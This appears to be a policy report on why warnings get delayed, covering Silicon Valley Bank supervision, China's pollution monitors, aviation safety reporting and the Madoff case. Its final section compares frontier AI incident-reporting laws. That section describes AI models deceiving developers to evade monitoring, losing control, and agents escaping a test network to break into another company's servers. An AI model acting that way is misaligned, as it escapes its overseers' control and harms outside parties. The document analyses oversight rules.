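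The case gives some support to both sides. A "Deficient-1" rating carries a presumption of enforcement action, which worked as intended in August 2022, when supervisors issued the rating and immediately announced a memorandum. But officials could postpone the rating, so most of the delay happened before the presumption applied. GAO's other proposal might avoid this delay. The agency asked Congress to require action when measures such as interest-rate risk or business concentration pass set levels, as the law already does for capital. FDIC officials saw the benefit but warned that the measures relevant to past crises might not matter in the next one.

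### The changes of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve raised its threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Between 2017 and 2020 the bank grew rapidly, but examiners' hours on it fell by more than 40%, partly because of the pandemic. In 2020 officials classed the bank as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five examinations.

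Staff also told the reviewers that they had come to feel pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this.

The old rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The reviewers estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and they thought this would have forced it to act. They conceded that the bank might have deliberately stayed below the thresholds at which those rules applied, and that the effect of the policy changes was hard to judge.

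The reviewers were not neutral on this point, since Michael Barr, the Board official who led the review, was judging the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accepted that the bank's managers and supervisors had failed. But it named inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases as the third key factor, instead of the 2018 reform. Higher rates explain the bank's losses but not why its supervisors were slow to react to them.

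A better objection is that supervisors were already slow before 2018. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the anonymous author bankregblog, points out that a study for the New York Reserve Bank after the 2008 crisis had already found excessive risk aversion and deference. The delays also continued after Quarles left the post in October 2021. The policy changes probably made an old habit worse, and they certainly delayed the move to a larger team.

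### Thirteen findings on computers and one on interest rates

Some critics think the supervisors wrote too many findings on the wrong subjects. Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had strayed from its purpose and come to resemble management consulting. On this view, more rules or tougher examiners would not help unless examiners focused again on the risks that cause banks to fail.

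The open findings partly support this. Of the 31, thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates. In 2020, when the bank's assets passed $100 billion, GAO counted nine new findings, none of them on liquidity or risk management. Part of the cause was a computer model that the Federal Reserve used to plan examinations. The recommended time for liquidity was 50 hours in 2019, out of 4,870 for the whole bank, and 50 hours again in 2020. Several officials told the inspector general that the Federal Reserve had designed the model for much smaller banks.

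In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk but passed them on only as advice. In June 2022 a separate surveillance team at the Board, which studied data on many banks at once, named the bank's parent company among those with the largest unrealised losses (the fall in value of bonds that a bank has not yet sold) and put it on a watch list. The team warned that a large withdrawal of deposits could force such banks to sell bonds at a loss, which happened nine months later. In their August 2022 letter, the examiners still counted the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds in its favour. On 14 February 2023, supervisors told the Board of Governors that the bank's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital by the previous autumn.

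The Federal Reserve had detected the central risk, but the warning had little effect on the people writing the findings. The draft memorandum covered the directors' oversight, risk management, computer systems, liquidity planning, suppliers and internal audit, but not interest rates. Even if supervisors had delivered it in September 2022, it might not have saved the bank. By then the losses were large, and the bank had removed the hedges that would have protected it against further rate rises. Action in 2021, when rates were still near zero, would have had a better chance of saving it.

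Examiners are also used to seeing findings closed. The OCC issued 6,775 formal concerns between January 2018 and May 2023 and closed about 72% of them within two years.

### Why supervisors protect their earlier judgements

Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor delays or softens action against a firm with known problems. It can be sensible, since some weak banks recover and a public warning can start a run. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor explained why supervisors may choose it too often.

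In their model, the public can't see how well a supervisor monitors banks. Closing a bank reflects badly on its supervisor, as well as on the bank, because a capable supervisor would presumably have kept it out of trouble. Suppose that if he closes a weak bank today, the insurance fund loses $1 billion and he loses one unit of reputation. If he waits, the bank has a 30% chance of recovering, and then nobody learns of his mistake. Otherwise it fails later, and the fund loses $2 billion and he loses 1.2 units. By waiting, he raises the fund's average loss from $1 billion to $1.4 billion but lowers his own from one unit to 0.84. He therefore waits, even though he knows that the public will probably pay more.

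If the model is right, supervisors who had no part in the earlier supervision should act sooner. Silicon Valley Bank got a new supervisory team in 2021, which proposed a downgrade within months but deferred to a group that included officials from the institutions that had set the old rating. This fits the model fairly well, but the reviewers found no unethical behaviour, and a sincere belief that a recent rating was probably right would have had the same effect.

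*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found, across many banks, that ratings depended partly on which supervisor did the examination. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. The schedule is fixed in advance, so differences in ratings are unlikely to arise because one side gets weaker banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of those downgrades when their turn came. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

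The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Differences in how much weight state and federal supervisors gave to the local economy explained more of the leniency, and differences in staff and money explained some. A state official who worries that a downgrade will reduce lending in a struggling town is not being selfish, though the cost of a later failure falls largely on a national insurance fund. The study compares state supervisors with federal ones, so it doesn't show that federal supervisors are strict enough.

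Elections affect the timing too. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), by Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç, examined large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence shortly before an election than after one, even when Brown and Dinç allowed for the state of the economy and of the bank. Bank failures don't naturally follow the electoral calendar, so the most likely explanation is that politicians delayed the bad news, as Wuhan's officials may have done during their annual meetings. The size of the effect may differ in the United States, where agencies are more independent and closing a bank is less political than in some of these countries.

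### Silence at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and warns them of risks, but has no power over their banks. A 2011 report by its Independent Evaluation Office, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, examined why the IMF had given so little warning of the 2008 crisis. The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that a major crisis in the large, rich economies was unlikely. They also found that staff had reasons to keep contrary opinions to themselves.

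Several senior IMF staff thought a strong dissenting view could ruin a career. Others felt they could go only so far in criticising the largest member countries, which are also the IMF's largest shareholders. An economist whose reassuring forecast proved wrong did not suffer for it if everyone else had forecast the same. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, had warned publicly in 2005 that changes in finance might have made the world riskier, but the evaluators found that his warning hardly affected the IMF's work.

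Rajan's case suggests that fear was not the only problem, because he was senior and willing to speak, and his colleagues mostly disagreed with him. Staff who explain their silence after a crisis may also remember more private doubt than they had at the time. The evaluation is still useful alongside the American cases, because the IMF's economists also kept close to the prevailing opinion, even though they had no bank closures to answer for and no enforcement documents to draft.

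### New limits on formal findings

The first reforms after the bank failures of 2023 pushed supervisors to act sooner. When Signature Bank in New York failed, two days after Silicon Valley Bank, some of the FDIC's liquidity recommendations to the bank had been open since 2018. In August 2023, the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision to delay.

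Policy has since moved the other way. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports that the OCC and the FDIC proposed limits on formal findings in October 2025 and adopted them on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. To call a practice "unsafe or unsound", the usual ground for an enforcement order, the agencies must now show that it departs from prudent banking. They must also show that it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or to cause a material loss to the insurance fund. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) explains that the standard for a matter requiring attention is largely the same, except that a breach of banking law also qualifies. Examiners may still make informal suggestions, but they can't treat these as findings.

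The FDIC is also abolishing its separate category of matters requiring board attention, which the 2023 instruction covered. It will convert open ones into matters requiring attention or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound” Practices* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. In June 2026 testimony on the Federal Reserve's website, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that staff had reviewed every open matter requiring attention and that many concerned faults in procedure or paperwork that did not threaten the bank.

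Supporters argue that too many minor findings take up bank staff's time and hide the important ones. They also think examiners had been making policy in private, bank by bank, when agencies should make it through public rules. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) cites Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The thirteen findings on computer systems and data support this argument.

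Opponents reply that poor policies and controls often come before financial trouble, so a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. They also object that "likely" excludes improbable but severe dangers. The agencies declined to set a percentage, such as 10% or 51%, and said only that harm must be more than "merely possible". Under the formula for the alarm threshold, a private finding should need only a low probability of harm, because its burden is small compared with the damage from a bank failure. Supporters could answer that hundreds of findings together are a large burden, because each takes attention away from the others.

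Under the new standard, an examiner could probably have justified a finding on Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses in mid-2022, when the surveillance team was already reporting them. The six liquidity findings of November 2021 would have been harder to defend, because they concerned stress tests and emergency plans at a bank whose liquidity looked ample and had a top rating. Those findings were among the earliest warnings about the weakness that mattered when the bank failed in March 2023.

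The rule also does little about delays after the findings. It requires examiners to base their conclusions on "objective facts and sound reasoning", but Federal Reserve staff attributed some of their slowness to a similar demand for proof. American Action Forum supports the rule's aim but doubts that much will change unless the agencies' internal culture does. Delay can also hurt banks that have fixed their problems. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that staff had taken several months to update supervisory marks after banks resolved the issues (Campbell, 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*).

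## What happens when reports can go around the hierarchy

Hospital heads in Wuhan and committees of bank supervisors in San Francisco and Washington could all delay a warning. One remedy is to let reports bypass such people. This happened by accident when China's national disease control centre learned of the Wuhan outbreak from the city's leaked notices. Governments also let reports bypass the hierarchy deliberately, by sending instrument readings straight to the capital, protecting staff who report mistakes, or taking complaints from outsiders.

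### Air monitors that report directly

China's city environment bureaus used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government judged city leaders partly on these readings, so bureaus had reason to leave out the most polluted hours or report lower numbers. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones. In waves with deadlines in 2013 and 2014, the government connected stations across the country to a network that sends readings to the capital in real time and alerts officials when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

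In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) used the switch to estimate how much pollution cities had been hiding. They gathered daily readings from 654 stations in 123 cities, along with the date each city switched. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same, so if cities had reported honestly, the readings should have continued smoothly through the switch. The researchers fitted separate trends before and after that date, adjusted for weather and season, and measured the gap between them. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, which suggests that cities had been leaving out about a third of the pollution.

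Other explanations for the jump fit poorly. Satellite measurements did not change at the switch, and neither did readings from US consulates in five cities. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline, so it is unlikely that cities caused it by picking a convenient date. The researchers also tested whether the new system's requirement for more hours of data a day caused the jump, and ruled it out. Sulphur dioxide, which seldom affected a city's pollution score, showed no significant jump.

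The jump was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities with continuous data. It tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities, but the researchers found little connection with the share of local officials convicted of corruption. That suggests the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular officials. Residents had also lacked information they could use. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, although officials were also publicising air pollution more then.

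Automation stopped the bureaus from editing the numbers, but officials still had access to the instruments. In March 2016 the head of a district bureau in Xi'an had employees sneak into monitoring stations and stuff cotton gauze into the samplers, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). China Daily reported that people in Linfen tampered with six stations more than 100 times in a year. The direct feed helped catch them, because the national monitoring centre noticed abnormal data, but not until March 2018.

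In 2016 the central government transferred the running of pollution monitoring stations from cities to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other work to the firm that ran their monitors. Among cities and firms that did any such business, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion. Fisman and Wang had found similar behaviour among officials facing limits on accidental deaths.

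The researchers roughly estimate that these arrangements undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them. The evidence is weaker than for the switch to automatic reporting, because cities chose whether to award contracts and satellites measure pollution near the ground only roughly. The central government had expected this kind of problem, so it paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces, but local governments could still offer them contracts.

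Automatic data also covers only dangers that somebody has already decided to measure. China's category for unexplained pneumonia would largely meet that condition, because most of its criteria are routine measurements. Lv and colleagues proposed a feed from hospital records. Officials in Wuhan would have found it much harder to divert than reports that hospitals typed in, but it would also have sent laboratories far more cases than they could handle.

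### Protection for people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that found information was poorly shared.

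The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, so it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It deletes everything that could identify the people involved, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes its findings periodically.

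The FAA does not ask for the original reports and may not use them to penalise anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, the reporter can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the reporter

- broke the rule inadvertently,
- has had no violation found against them in the previous five years, and
- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

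The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes, or any violation that shows the person is not competent to fly. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the names still attached. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

This safe harbour removes the fear of punishment and also gives pilots a reason to report, because a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude and keeps quiet gives up the waiver. Reporting is therefore in the pilot's interest even if the event probably meant nothing, and AOPA notes that pilots often file for this reason. Such a pilot's threshold for reporting is close to zero, while the official in the earlier example needed a 50% chance of danger before speaking up. The waiver binds only the FAA, however, so a mechanic who is afraid of an employer has to rely on anonymity. Anonymity makes follow-up harder, because once NASA has returned the strip, it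 has no record of whom to ask if a later report makes the first one look important.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 1.5 million reports since April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a website for pilots. Hoffmann (2010), in an FAA magazine, mentions versions in Brazil, China and Spain, and adaptations in medicine and on the railways. This shows that people use and copy the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. More reports of a hazard can mean more danger or more willingness to report it, and there is no comparable aviation system without protected reporting to use as a baseline.

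### Separate channels for learning and punishment

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare, to see what AI reporting could borrow. Wei and Heim call the aviation system the "gold standard" among voluntary systems not run by a regulator.

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually receive the reports that companies must make by law. Reports meant for learning usually go to agencies that can't punish anyone, which may find it easier to win the trust of people who report. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Few systems serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

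Incidents include near misses as well as events that did harm, and near misses give the strongest reason for a voluntary channel. After a near miss there is no victim to complain and often no damage to find. The people involved may be the only ones who know, and a regulator can't easily enforce a duty to report something nobody else noticed. Compulsory reporting makes more sense for serious harm, which others are likely to discover anyway.

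Several reporting channels can also fill one another's gaps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

The review describes what industries do, drawing mainly on existing literature. It does not test whether industries with one design have fewer accidents than those with another.

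### Fifteen thousand close calls near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, reviewed 944,179 commercial flight operations there between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically, Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time".

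The 85 closest calls come to about two a month, few enough for one analyst to examine each. All 15,214 events amount to about a dozen a day, and after a collision it is easy to see which records mattered, but distance is an obvious way to sort them.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had not analysed this information sufficiently or acted on it in time. The FAA had also failed to act on local controllers' recommendations. The board heard that the controllers' own managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

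The collision also shows a drawback of sending reports to an agency without regulatory power. Such an agency can win reporters' trust, but it can't move a helicopter route. Even when the reporter has done everything right, the agency must escalate the report again and persuade the regulator to act.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing outside the usual chain of command, often to a regulator or the press, and often about their employer. Employees tend to know more than outsiders, who have to rely on what they can see, but employees also have more to lose by reporting.

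Harry Markopolos was an outsider, a financial analyst who concluded that Bernard Madoff, a prominent stock trader, was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. He sent versions of his complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including Madoff's impossibly steady returns and the unrealistic volume of options he claimed to trade. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

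The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails to find out why the agency had failed to uncover Madoff's Ponzi scheme. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and conducted two investigations and three examinations. It never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party, which Kotz's consultants considered the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme. The table lists the evidence the SEC could have obtained.

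| SEC inquiry | Evidence within reach | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination and investigation | Trading records at the central securities depository | Got the records from Madoff instead |
| First examination of 2004–05 | Trade data held by the securities dealers' association | Drafted a request and never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | A reply from a financial institution that Madoff's account had shown no activity | Did not follow it up |
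| Investigation from 2006 | A report that Madoff had no options positions on a particular date | Took no further steps |

Different offices ran the two nearly identical examinations of 2004–05, and neither knew about the other until one team found out from Madoff. The attorney who did most of the work on the later investigation had joined the SEC 19 months before and had never led one, Benefits Canada reported. Another investigator admitted to "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst" in emails quoted in Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). The staff turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence and spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He agreed to register in August 2006, and they effectively closed the case, according to Hamilton (2009). The SEC did not examine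 him as a registered adviser before he confessed.

Markopolos's report reached the right office without any superior stopping it. Kotz found no sign that personal ties to Madoff's family or interference by senior officials had influenced the SEC's work. Markopolos, who had good reason to suspect corruption, agreed. In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he blamed "systemic and structural incompetence".

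There was reason to suspect Madoff at the time. Private firms that saw the same warning signs decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents. The SEC's own staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Their failure did further harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. A regulator that receives a true warning and appears to clear the suspect can leave the public worse off than if nobody had complained.

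Markopolos recommended that the SEC set up a whistleblower office and pay rewards for information, and Congress provided for both in 2010. Rewards and legal protection, which some AI laws now give to employees, should persuade more people to come forward. But they would have done little for Markopolos's complaint, because the SEC had already received it three times.

### When a direct route is worth the extra work

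The case for letting reports bypass superiors depends on what those superiors do to the reports. In the earlier example, five superiors who knew no more than the person reporting lost two-thirds of the real signals. A direct route recovers those signals but takes about three times the work.

The well-informed superiors lost only about a quarter. Going around them recovers that quarter, but the receiving body has to check more than 20 times as many reports. If it lacks the staff, it may miss more than the superiors did.

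A bypass is most useful when superiors have a reason to hide the danger, as Chinese cities did with air pollution, because the real warnings are then the first ones they remove. It can also run alongside the ordinary route. American pilots who report to NASA must still make any reports the FAA requires, so the protected channel adds information without relieving anyone of the duty to report.

Kotz's proposals for the SEC dealt with what happens after a report arrives. He was considering deadlines for vetting tips and starting examinations, and a requirement that someone experienced in the subject review a tip before staff drop it. Staff would interview the sources of credible complaints and check a sample of trades with independent third parties whenever someone alleged fraud. The SEC would also record who decided not to act on a complaint and why. That rule would have required someone to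 write down why the SEC was not testing whether Madoff's trades existed.

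## What frontier AI developers must report, to whom and how fast

Harry Markopolos was able to suspect Madoff from outside by studying the fund's returns. When an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's own test systems, outsiders may have nothing to study, so lawmakers have begun to require developers to report on themselves. California's law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also requires reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their limits.

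### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch".

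California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers do not have to report incidents involving a model trained with computing power below the 10^26 threshold, however capable the model is.

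The reporting threshold is a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
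- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed.

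A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The public can also report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

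The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From 2027 it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. It does not have to investigate an incident, warn anyone or reply to the developer. The law sets a deadline for developers to report incidents but none for the office to act on their reports.

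California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model for its own work long before releasing it. The summaries cover risk assessments, so they may not include incidents.

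A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four-part definition of an incident as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report one. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also uses a "reasonable belief" standard. In California the clock starts when the developer discovers a critical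 safety incident, so a developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. In New York the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, though the "or" leaves some room for argument about which moment counts.

Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office must review them and consider passing them to the Attorney General. It may also make rules requiring developers to report more. It recovers its costs from large developers, whereas California's law provides no such income for the office that must read the reports.

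Illinois's Senate Bill 315 passed the House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72-hour reporting period only when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which removes the ambiguity in New York's law. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and both must review them. In New York and Illinois, penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, again only for large developers.

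Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. The laws share a definition, so its gaps appear in all three.

### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

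A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the definition, which is far lower than California's threshold of more than 50 people for a catastrophe. But the definition still requires harm, and the Act sets no reporting deadline in days.

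The deadlines are in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code allows more time for a death than for a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading.

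Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### What Washington has asked for

US companies have some general duties to disclose incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if neither rule applies.

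In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including a government one. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to immediately report any incident with their models and repair the harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A few days later the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, the job of designing a way for companies to tell the federal government about hacks and similar events.

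A day after that, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance does not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause.

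The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Developers can share information about both with the three agencies. The guidance recommends that they preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July, would turn some of this into law. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the report. The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's, but stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, notes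 that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report two weeks late could cost $14 million.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's. If Congress passed the bill, developers might report only to the federal government, although New York would still require a copy.

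### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which is nearly the same in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline and start of the clock | Who receives it | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Review it, and report yearly totals from 2027 |
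| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Review it, consider telling the Attorney General, and report yearly totals from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Review it, and report yearly totals by 2029 |
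| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No fixed steps, but it may investigate and fine |
| White House demand (October 2026) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, by a process still being designed | Not settled |
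| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Developers that choose to | Control incident or near miss | No legal deadline | The three agencies | No legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | As in the states, but no injury needed for stolen weights or loss of control | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | Review it, and report yearly totals from 2028 |

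### One break-in under each rule

Suppose a developer tests its agents' hacking skills on a closed network, and the agents get onto the internet and break into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under California's law, the developer can quickly rule out three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, so neither unauthorised access to weights nor loss of control qualifies. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which the law lists as a catastrophic danger, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

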